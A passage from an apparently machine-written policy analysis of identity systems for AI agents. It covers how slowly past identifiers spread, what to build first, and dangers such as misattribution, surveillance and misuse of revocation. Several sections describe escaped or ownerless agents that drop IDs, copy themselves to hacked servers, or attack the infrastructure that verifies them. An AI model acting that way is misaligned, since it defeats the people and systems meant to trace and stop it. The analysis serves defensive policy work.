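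The SEC adopted the rule in July 2012 and approved a detailed plan in November 2016. The exchanges missed their first deadline a year later and replaced their main contractor in 2019. Brokers began reporting in June 2020, ten years after the crash, and the customer database was not fully working until 2024.

Because of the delay, SEC staff had no audit trail when they studied the disorderly morning in August 2015 that set off more than 1,200 trading halts. They published their findings about four months after the event. They had the new data for January 2021, when amateur investors drove up the share price of GameStop, a video game retailer. The data helped them work out who had been trading, but their report didn't appear until October. The audit trail seems to have improved the SEC's explanation more than it sped up the investigation.

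It also leaves out the futures market, where regulators found that the heavy selling of May 2010 began, so investigators would still need a second set of records if that crash were repeated. A system built after a disaster may not be adequate even for another disaster of the same kind.

### HTTPS

HTTPS, which encrypts a web connection and checks that the site is the one it claims to be, dates from the mid-1990s. At the end of 2015, about 40% of the pages Firefox users loaded used HTTPS, and the share passed half in early 2017. Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically in late 2015, and in 2018 Google's Chrome browser started to mark all sites without HTTPS as "not secure". Chan and colleagues note in *IDs for AI Systems* that HTTPS became normal without a central enforcer, through growing awareness of its benefits and through pressure from browsers, search engines and other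 organisations.

The slow spread of encryption left ordinary people exposed. In 2010, a free browser add-on called Firesheep let anyone in a café take over the Facebook accounts of others on the same wireless network, because Facebook encrypted little beyond the login page.

In two emergencies, how quickly HTTPS certificates were revoked depended on how many parties had to act. In 2011, an intruder at the Dutch company DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google and other sites, which somebody used to spy on people in Iran. A handful of browser makers could act for everybody by rejecting DigiNotar's certificates, and they did so within days of the discovery. In 2014, a software flaw called Heartbleed may have exposed the secret keys of a large share of secure websites. Thousands of administrators each had to replace and revoke their own site's certificate, and most of the affected sites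 hadn't revoked theirs three weeks later.

| System | Prompted by | Time until wide use | Use in a later crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Entity Identifier | Lehman's failure, 2008 | Over 9 years, and only in some markets | Data contained warnings about Archegos, but no regulator acted on them in time |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Share price crash, 2010 | 10 years until brokers reported | Helped explain the GameStop episode afterwards |
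| HTTPS | Online shopping, mid-1990s | About 20 years to reach half of page loads | Fast revocation in 2011, slow in 2014 |

The evidence therefore supports the second premise well. American caller authentication has also spread slowly, and under half of calls were signed seven years after Congress required it. Agent IDs might spread faster, because software can request them automatically and a few companies run many of the agents. But getting thousands of banks, shops and cloud companies to check the IDs could easily take years.

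### Recognition, records and loose agents

The first premise is too strong, because a company can label its own instances and use the labels to search its logs even if nobody else recognises them. The LEI also became useful in derivatives when most eligible organisations did not have one. Identifying most of the agents involved in one dangerous activity, such as ordering synthetic DNA, may be more useful than identifying a moderate share of agents across all activities.

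The premise about records is the most convincing. An investigator can build a better search tool after an attack, but can't search a log that somebody deleted or never kept. If every company had deleted its records after 30 days, investigators of the 2026 break-ins could still have traced the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not Google's cases or the January break-in that Anthropic found seven months later. Keeping records for a year would have covered every case whose dates are public.

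A trace fails once anyone in the chain has deleted the logs it needs. If Larkfield keeps its logs for a year but Orrin deletes its own after a month, the police can't trace the scam call back to Larkfield after the first month. Chan and colleagues leave open how long an ID should stay accessible after its instance ends, though they mention that financial institutions must keep records for set periods.

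The fourth premise is true but less important than it sounds. Nobody can make an ownerless agent accept an ID, but an agent that got one earlier could have dropped it. Businesses can still change their rules after an escape. A cloud company could give all its existing customers a week to prove their identity, and copies of the agent on rented machines would then need a helper or a false name to stay. The European trading rule did something similar when it required companies that had traded for decades to get a code. Such a rule wouldn't affect copies on hacked servers, whether it was adopted before or after they appeared.

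### How soon the first catastrophe comes

The fifth premise conflicts with the second, although it appears to favour building everything at once. If a catastrophe is likely within a few years and a universal register takes nine years to build, the register will probably be late even if work starts today.

A simple model makes this clearer. Suppose that the first catastrophe has a constant chance *h* of arriving each year, and that a system takes *L* years to build and is useless until it is complete. Starting now instead of in three years makes a difference only if the catastrophe arrives after year *L* but before year *L* + 3. The chance of that is

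(1 − *h*)<sup>*L*</sup> × (1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>3</sup>)

The table compares a nine-year project, like the LEI, with a two-year one. Two years might be enough to set up better logs and emergency contacts at the largest companies.

| Yearly chance of the first catastrophe | Chance that a three-year head start matters, nine-year project | The same, two-year project |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9% | 5.6% |
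| 10% | 10.5% | 22% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 32% |

The yearly chances of a catastrophe are illustrative. The two projects gain about equally from an early start at 2%, but the quick project gains about 12 times as much at 30%. People who expect a catastrophe soon should therefore put the quick parts first, while the case for hurrying a universal register is strongest when the danger is moderate. The model undervalues a register that is useful before it is complete, as the LEI was in derivatives.

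The answer also depends on whether the world could recover from the first catastrophe. An attack that killed 60 people would meet California's threshold, but governments could still build a register before the next one, as they built the LEI after Lehman collapsed. If the first catastrophe was an agent population that nobody could ever remove, a register built afterward would be too late. But IDs would also help least in that case, because the copies needn't carry them.

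### The case against haste

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so embedded that change is slow and expensive. Supporters of early agent IDs worry that IDs will be hard to add if we wait until the harm is clear, while critics worry that a standard written before then could lock in the wrong design.

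It isn't yet clear what a register should count. Chan and colleagues offer rules for several awkward cases, and some of them are explicitly tentative:

- If a user reloads a saved instance, it keeps its old ID.
- If a conversation splits into two branches, each branch gets a new ID with a link to the original.
- If several instances combine into one system, the combination gets a new ID with links to its parts, which may still be running separately.
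- If a customer fine-tunes a model (trains it further), the part of the ID that names the system changes as well.

A deployer can't apply these rules to combinations it can't see, such as when a user runs two hosted instances and merges their answers in software at home. Registration could also be too slow for short-lived agents. If a registry took 100 milliseconds to issue an ID, an agent that lasts 20 milliseconds would be gone before its ID arrived. A standard designed around chat sessions might therefore need replacing just as businesses finished adopting it.

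The internet has already had trouble replacing a flawed standard. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to share routes, but any network can announce a route it doesn't have. Chan and colleagues recount how a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country in 2008 and accidentally took the site down worldwide. A version of BGP that lets networks verify announcements has spread slowly. A network that leaves a common standard may lose traffic, and the benefits of a new one appear only after enough others have switched. Competing ID systems might also fail to recognise each other's agents, which is a different problem and one that a dominant company might even profit from.

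Identification systems that are built early can sometimes be changed later. The LEI's managers added data on which company owns which after the codes were already in use, and fees fell by more than half in many countries between 2016 and 2019. In 2025, the SEC let firms leave the names, addresses and birth years of most individual investors out of the audit trail, out of concern that a breach could expose them. These changes to the data were possible because the basic identifier could stay the same. For agents, this suggests agreeing first on a short identifier and a way to verify it, and deciding later what a detailed profile should contain.

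A second reason to wait is that web platforms and payment companies are already building some of this infrastructure for their own use. Their systems could supply the identifiers for an emergency system, but somebody else would have to pay for the other parts. A shop needs to know whether it will get paid, and it has little reason to keep the record of a sale once the time for disputes has passed. It doesn't need to know which agent created which, whom to call in the middle of the night, or how to block 400,000 agents within a minute.

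The effort could also go to other work. Chan and colleagues suggest that organisations with few resources might prefer tools that work without wide adoption, and that infrastructure for distant capabilities can wait, though they take no position on which kind should come first. Bollinger and colleagues would prioritise long-term funding for monitors that don't depend on the AI industry. An engineer who spends a year on a register can't use that time for regular log searches, which would have saved more time than IDs in most of the 2026 break-ins.

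In 2024, *IDs for AI Systems* recommended only "limited experimentation", such as having deployers test whether links between parent and child agents were useful. Agents were much weaker then. The 2025 paper on infrastructure, which shares three authors with the earlier paper, states more confidently that agents will need such systems. The older advice still makes sense for universal rules, because nobody has yet shown which information in an ID helps in an emergency. It makes less sense for logs, which cannot lock anybody into a bad standard in the same way.

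### Whether the break-ins of 2026 sped up construction

Another reply to the build-early argument is that smaller incidents will give enough warning. Governments acted on the LEI only after a financial crisis, and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face might have prompted similar action on agent IDs after far less harm. Calls for agent IDs did grow louder that summer, but their timing and stated reasons suggest that the break-in caused only some of them.

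Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, joined the advisory council of Innovation Labs in July. The project's system, DNSid, would tie an agent's identity to an existing domain name and back it with cryptographic proof. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the project has submitted the design to the internet's main standards body. The announcement came on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so it can't have been a response. The project belongs to Identity Digital, which runs domain-name registries and stands to gain if agents need domain names.

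*US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 12 August 2026) reported that Doug Cossa, the chief information officer for the US intelligence agencies, had called for "a common identity system". Cossa was concerned about access, because security staff had spent years giving each user as few permissions as possible and now had to give agents everything they needed to work independently. Cossa's office planned to begin pilots in the autumn with the government's own agents, whose owners are known and cooperative.

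In November, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed agents at its meeting in San Francisco. One session, AUDIT, covered delegation and traceability in a "birds of a feather" format, which the IETF often uses before deciding whether to set up a working group. Participants at the meeting were still discussing the difference between identifying software and identifying an instance, which Chan and colleagues had raised in 2024. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) gives four reasons for identifying agents: settling liability, serving them better, security, and protecting business models. Some of these, Flanagan adds, may not require identifying the agent.

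The break-in had a clearer effect on other measures, since the SAFE reporting scheme, Anthropic's search of its logs and OpenAI's extra monitoring all followed it. The August workshop on agent IDs also discussed the break-in, but designing an ID system is only an early step. The G20 endorsed a design for the LEI in 2012, and the main surge in registrations came more than five years later.

People can also draw the wrong lesson from a warning. The agents in the July 2026 incident belonged to a company that admitted responsibility, so the incident is a good argument for emergency contacts between companies, but it is much less useful for working out how to handle agents without owners.

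### What to build first

The order in which to introduce measures depends partly on whether each is useful before most other parties adopt it, and whether anyone could add it once an attack has begun.

| Measure | Useful if only some adopt it? | Possible to add during or after an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Logs that separate one instance from another | Yes | Not for anything that has already happened |
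| Emergency contacts at companies that run powerful agents | Yes | Partly, but finding the right people costs days |
| Tested revocation | Yes, among those who take part | Not reliably |
| ID checks for a few dangerous purchases | Partly, because buyers can go elsewhere | Yes, for later purchases |
| Universal registration | Very little | Yes, for agents whose owners cooperate |

Logs should come first. A deployer could record each agent instance, its parent, the customer's account and every outside connection, and keep these records for at least a year. It could use its own labels at first and translate them once a common standard exists. Logging would reduce privacy, so a deployer might keep the connection records longer than the conversations.

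Perhaps a few dozen companies run most of the powerful hosted agents, so setting up emergency contacts would cost so little that waiting until after a catastrophe is hard to justify. Sending a mock report every few months would show whether anyone answers.

Revocation needs practice because failures often come from parts that nobody thought about, like the model version that OpenAI overlooked in its July shutdown. In a drill, a registry could revoke the ID of a harmless test agent and measure how long 20 banks took to refuse it. If 19 refused it within a minute but one used a list it updated only once a day, the drill would reveal the gap before an attacker found it. The drill should also include restoring the ID, since a bank may hesitate to cut off anyone if it fears cutting off honest customers permanently.

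Checks on dangerous purchases could follow, starting with the sellers that already verify their customers. Universal registration can wait until the disputes about instances, branches and sub-agents have settled, but a small working version would make a later rollout much faster. Issuers were able to create 48,000 new codes in a month under Europe's trading rule because they, the code format and the database had all existed for years before the deadline.

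## Could identification make catastrophic risks worse?

A register of agents set up before a catastrophe would also be ready for anyone who wanted to misuse it. A stolen ID could lead one government to blame another for an attack, and whoever runs the register could shut down a rival's agents. Critics fear that IDs would expose users to surveillance and drive the most dangerous users to systems that nobody monitors.

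### Blaming the wrong country

A false accusation can ruin an innocent user in a fraud case and could start a war between nuclear powers. RAND ran its rogue-AI exercise four times in 2025, each time starting with a fictional cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants said that if China was responsible, the attack was an act of war, and they would need to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, and they didn't learn who was responsible until the second half of the exercise, set a week later.

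During that week, an agent ID leading to a Chinese company would have been tempting evidence. Other clues may also be getting less reliable. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) finds that AI agents can imitate the documented habits of state hacking groups, which makes it easier to frame another country.

A government planning an attack has little reason to identify itself, so an ID is better evidence of an accident than of an attack. The table uses invented figures to show how officials should revise their beliefs when they find a Chinese company's ID on the agents.

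| Explanation | Chance before finding the ID | Chance that the agents would carry it | Chance after finding the ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government attacked | 40% | 2% | 5% |
| Somebody else attacked | 40% | 10% | 27% |
| The company's agents escaped | 20% | 50% | 68% |

On these figures, the ID should make officials much less suspicious of the Chinese government, but frightened officials might become more suspicious. A government could leave a real company's ID on its agents to make an attack look like an accident. If that possibility raised the 2% to 20%, the chance that the government was responsible would be 36% after officials found the ID, about the same as before.

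Chan and colleagues advise against treating IDs as conclusive evidence, and add that everyone with access to an ID should be able to see when somebody has compromised it. That helps only after someone discovers the theft. RAND's participants suggested starting with measures that make sense whoever is responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that may be compromised. These would give investigators time to check the ID against other evidence. Countries can frame each other without agent IDs, so IDs increase the danger mainly if officials trust them too much.

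### False confidence

Businesses could also trust IDs too much, especially IDs that come with a safety certificate. Something similar happened with websites in the 2000s, when many displayed a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software tested sites for junk mail, spyware and similar problems. By this measure, 5.4% of sites with the TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it.

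Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. When a seal is easy to get, dishonest sites have a strong reason to apply for it. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments, and its income came from the companies it certified. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and decided that none required a member to change its practices. The membership also seems to have become less trustworthy. Judged by their later behaviour, none of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 in January 2006.

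TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes. Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. A site could also obey TRUSTe's privacy rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But a visitor who took the seal as a general sign of honesty would still have been misled.

A stricter seal, BBBOnLine, did better, with only 3 of its 287 sites (about 1%) untrustworthy, although this is too few sites to rule out chance. Its reviewers examined applicants in more detail, which created a backlog, and the programme later closed to new applicants. A registry vetting millions of agents would face the same tradeoff between care and speed. The FCC has proposed raising the standards for the grades used in American caller authentication, where even the top grade turned out to be weak evidence of honesty.

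A certificate could contribute to a catastrophe if it leads a business to drop a check that works. Suppose a DNA company's staff catch 95% of dangerous orders. If the company stops reviewing orders from certified agents, and 30% of attackers manage to get a certificate, staff will catch only 66.5%.

Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal to tie an agent's ID to a fingerprint of its model, so that any change to the model invalidates the ID. This would expose a swapped model but not a hijacked agent, so the DNA company should keep reviewing every order. Edelman also suggests publishing complaints about certifiers' members and making certifiers liable for careless certificates. Both measures could work for agents.

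### Driving users to unmonitored systems

Strict ID rules could push people toward or away from running their own agents, depending on who demands the ID. If model providers demand it, some users will switch to open-weight models on their own machines, where no provider can see what they do. Users may instead move toward hosted agents if banks and shops demand it. Chan and colleagues warn that people who run their own agents could be locked out of services or forced to use a deployer unless they have an easy way to get IDs. That would be unfair to them, but it would let providers monitor more agents.

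Suppose that 100 people misuse a hosted model and the provider catches 60. It then introduces identity checks, which drive away 30 of the 100 and help it catch 80% of the 70 who stay. The provider now catches 56, so the number who escape rises from 40 to 44, including the 30 who left. It would have to catch 86% of those who stay to match its earlier total. The example slightly overstates the harm, because the people who leave will probably have to use a less capable model.

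Exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France illustrate how governments lose leverage when such a move happens. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which criminals exploited a fictional model called FlowGPT, whose developer had government backing. In the second half, an equally capable open-weight competitor with few safeguards appeared, and the officials lost the leverage they had had over FlowGPT. But the competitor's appearance was scripted, so the exercises are not evidence that ID rules would push users towards open models.

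Providers can reduce the incentive to leave by accepting a pseudonymous ID for ordinary use and asking for a legal identity only before granting dangerous capabilities. Some attackers would leave anyway. Many ARTEX users chose cheap open models with weak safeguards even without an ID requirement.

### What the records reveal

Flanagan asks how much a service could learn about a person by observing their agents. A record of visits to airline websites suggests that someone wants to travel. Instructions to an agent might also reveal that the traveller has a medical condition and is going to a job interview without telling their employer. Anyone who could link several agents to the same person would learn far more.

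Flanagan also points out that a service can check that an agent has permission to do something without knowing who gave it. A hotel, for example, mostly needs to know that it will get paid. Whether the service needs the information is a useful test for each field in an agent profile, and many fields would probably fail it for everyday purchases.

Chan and colleagues note that a deployer's database linking IDs to accounts could leak, or a government could force the deployer to hand it over. Even without names, the times and details of an agent's activities may be enough to identify its user. Companies and political groups could also follow a long-lived ID from service to service, as advertisers do with cookies, and try to influence what the agent buys or how its user votes.

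A leaked register could also help someone plan a mass attack. To recall a faulty model version, a registry needs to find every agent that uses it. An attacker who found a flaw in that version could use the register to find vulnerable hospitals and power companies. Deployers could reduce this danger by keeping the technical details themselves and answering the registry's questions during a recall, but this would slow the recall.

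Some critics see agent IDs as a tool of mass control. They argue that a body certifying personal agents as safe would need to know what those agents know, including their users' illnesses and relationships, and that in an authoritarian country nobody could stop the government from using this information. They would therefore require IDs only for the agents of businesses and governments. This would protect most people's privacy and still cover an AI company's escaped agents, but someone planning an attack could use a personal agent to avoid identification.

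### Splitting the link between agent and person

The main technical reply to the surveillance objection is to divide the information so that no single body can link an agent to a person. Pairwise pseudonymous identifiers, which differ for each service, make it harder for services to compare records. Zero-knowledge proofs, which Otsuka and colleagues discuss, let an agent prove that it has a valid credential without revealing anything else. But neither method stops a registry from misusing the information it holds.

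In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe a Chinese national system that splits the registry's information between two government agencies, an arrangement they call split-knowledge binding. They come from the organisations that built and run the system, and the first author heads a company with a stake in it. The paper was published before the planned launch in the third quarter of 2026 and contains no results from the system's use.

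A person registers an agent as follows:

1. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, checks the person's identity, including their face. It does this only once per person.
2. The ministry sends the State Information Center, a public body under the economic planning agency, a reference number that stands for the person but doesn't reveal their name.
3. The Center links this number to the person's agent and gives the agent a credential.
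4. When the agent uses a service that requires accountability, it presents a new proof based on the credential. The service keeps the proof but doesn't learn the person's name.

| Who | What they hold | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The reference number and the person's name | Which agents the person has |
| State Information Center | The reference number and the person's agents | The person's name |
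| A service the agent uses | The agent's identifier and a record of its calls | The reference number and the name |

Identifying the person behind an agent takes two legal orders. An authority first compels the Center to disclose the agent's reference number, then compels the ministry to match that number to a name. Only that authority sees both records. A thief who stole only one of the databases couldn't connect agents with names, which is an advantage over a single register.

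The split does much less to restrain the state, which can lawfully compel both agencies. No technical control prevents an improper request, and neither agency tells the person that they have been unmasked. Each agency can log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs to look for abuse. The Center can also link all of one person's agents to the same reference number and build a profile, which a single order could then connect to a name.

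He and colleagues acknowledge that critics could see the system as a way to make the agent economy visible to the state while offering privacy only from businesses. They point out that registration is voluntary under current law. They consider the design defensible only where courts credibly restrain the authorities. They are unusually candid about their own system, but they don't judge whether China meets that condition, which is what users most need to know.

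The system also has weaknesses as a tracing tool. Sub-agents can share their parent's cryptographic key, and when they do, investigators can't tell from a trace which of them acted. Since the face check happens only once, criminals could pay one person to pass it and then register any number of agents in that person's name.

#### Requiring several keys

A cryptographic alternative splits the key among several bodies, so nobody can unmask a person unless enough of them cooperate. He and colleagues concede that this protects better against abuse, but warn that legitimate traces would fail if too few bodies were available.

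That depends on how many bodies have to agree. Suppose each body independently has an 80% chance of answering a proper request in time and a 10% chance of giving in to an improper one.

| Who must agree | Proper requests that succeed in time | Improper requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 80% | 10% |
| Two bodies out of two | 64% | 1% |
| Three bodies out of five | 94% | 0.9% |

Requiring any three of five bodies to cooperate gives about the same protection as requiring both of two, and is much more reliable in an emergency. But the bodies have to be independent, because a government that appoints and controls all five can obtain the keys as easily as it can order two agencies to cooperate.

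### Power over revocation

Splitting knowledge doesn't stop revocation from being misused, because a registry can cut off a person's agents without knowing who the person is. In the Chinese system, services would reject the agents at the next check. He et al. call this a "pseudonymous kill switch". The Center is technically able to use it alone, but the rules require a formal request from an authorised government agency. It isn't settled which agencies may make requests, how a person could appeal, or whether the public would learn how often this happens.

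Such a switch would help against an attacker, but a government could also use it against a critic. If agents ran a newspaper's payments and distribution, suspending those agents for the week before an election could silence the paper. The more work agents do in an economy, the more useful this power would be to a group trying to seize control of the country.

Companies that run private registries could also abuse identification. *AgentHub* (2025), a proposal for a registry of agents, warns of opaque takedowns and of registries becoming closed systems controlled by a few vendors. A vendor that both sold agents and ran a registry could suspend a competitor's agents and claim it did so for security.

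Outsiders might also take over the system. Reid and colleagues note that agents could attack or capture the infrastructure used to verify them. Someone who stole a registry's revocation key could disable the agents defending a hospital's network just as an attack began. IDs that expire daily would help against ownerless agents, but they would make the registry an even better target, because taking it offline for a day would leave every honest agent that depended on it without an ID.

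*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes an independent registry that would record each halt and whose operator would owe duties to a court or regulator. An open format would let other registries issue records too. But participating services would refuse every unregistered agent, so a wrongful revocation would shut an agent out of all of them. A time limit would help. For example, an emergency suspension could lapse after 72 hours unless a court extended it.

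None of this would help much if the government controlled the court. The danger is therefore greatest with a compulsory register of all agents, since a newspaper probably couldn't carry on without any working agents. ID checks for a few dangerous purchases would give a would-be dictator little power, because a newspaper could carry on without permission to order dangerous DNA.

### Whether safeguards slow an emergency trace

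Legal safeguards take time. If each of the two orders takes a day, finding the name behind an agent takes two days. That delay would have made little difference in most of the 2026 break-ins, where months passed before anyone started looking, but it could matter in a fast attack like the one on Hugging Face.

But stopping an agent doesn't require its owner's name. The registry can suspend the ID, and it could also forward a victim's warning to the owner without revealing who the owner is. Companies need less protection than individuals because, as He and colleagues note, their identities are largely public already. A registry could therefore publish which company runs an agent and require legal orders only to unmask individuals. Victims of a company's escaped agents would then know immediately which company to contact.

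If an individual is suspected of a mass attack, a judge on call could approve both orders within an hour, and a court could review the decision afterwards. Authorities might then start using the emergency procedure for ordinary crimes. In the European exercises, Shamir and colleagues found that officials without agreed thresholds spent time debating whether they were facing a crisis. Setting a threshold in advance, such as a credible threat to more than 50 lives, would save time and limit the procedure's use.

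National borders are likely to cause longer delays. He and colleagues predict that countries with strong legal protections will refuse tracing requests from countries without them. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reports in *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) that China announced seven guidance documents on connecting agents in June 2026, partly to improve traceability, while there was still no international consensus on managing agents' identities. If an attack passed through agents registered in China and the United States, investigators might wait weeks for an answer, even if each country could identify its own users within an hour. Meanwhile, officials would have to decide whether the other country was responsible. An agreement between the two governments on how to exchange evidence would probably reduce the danger more than weakening domestic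 safeguards.
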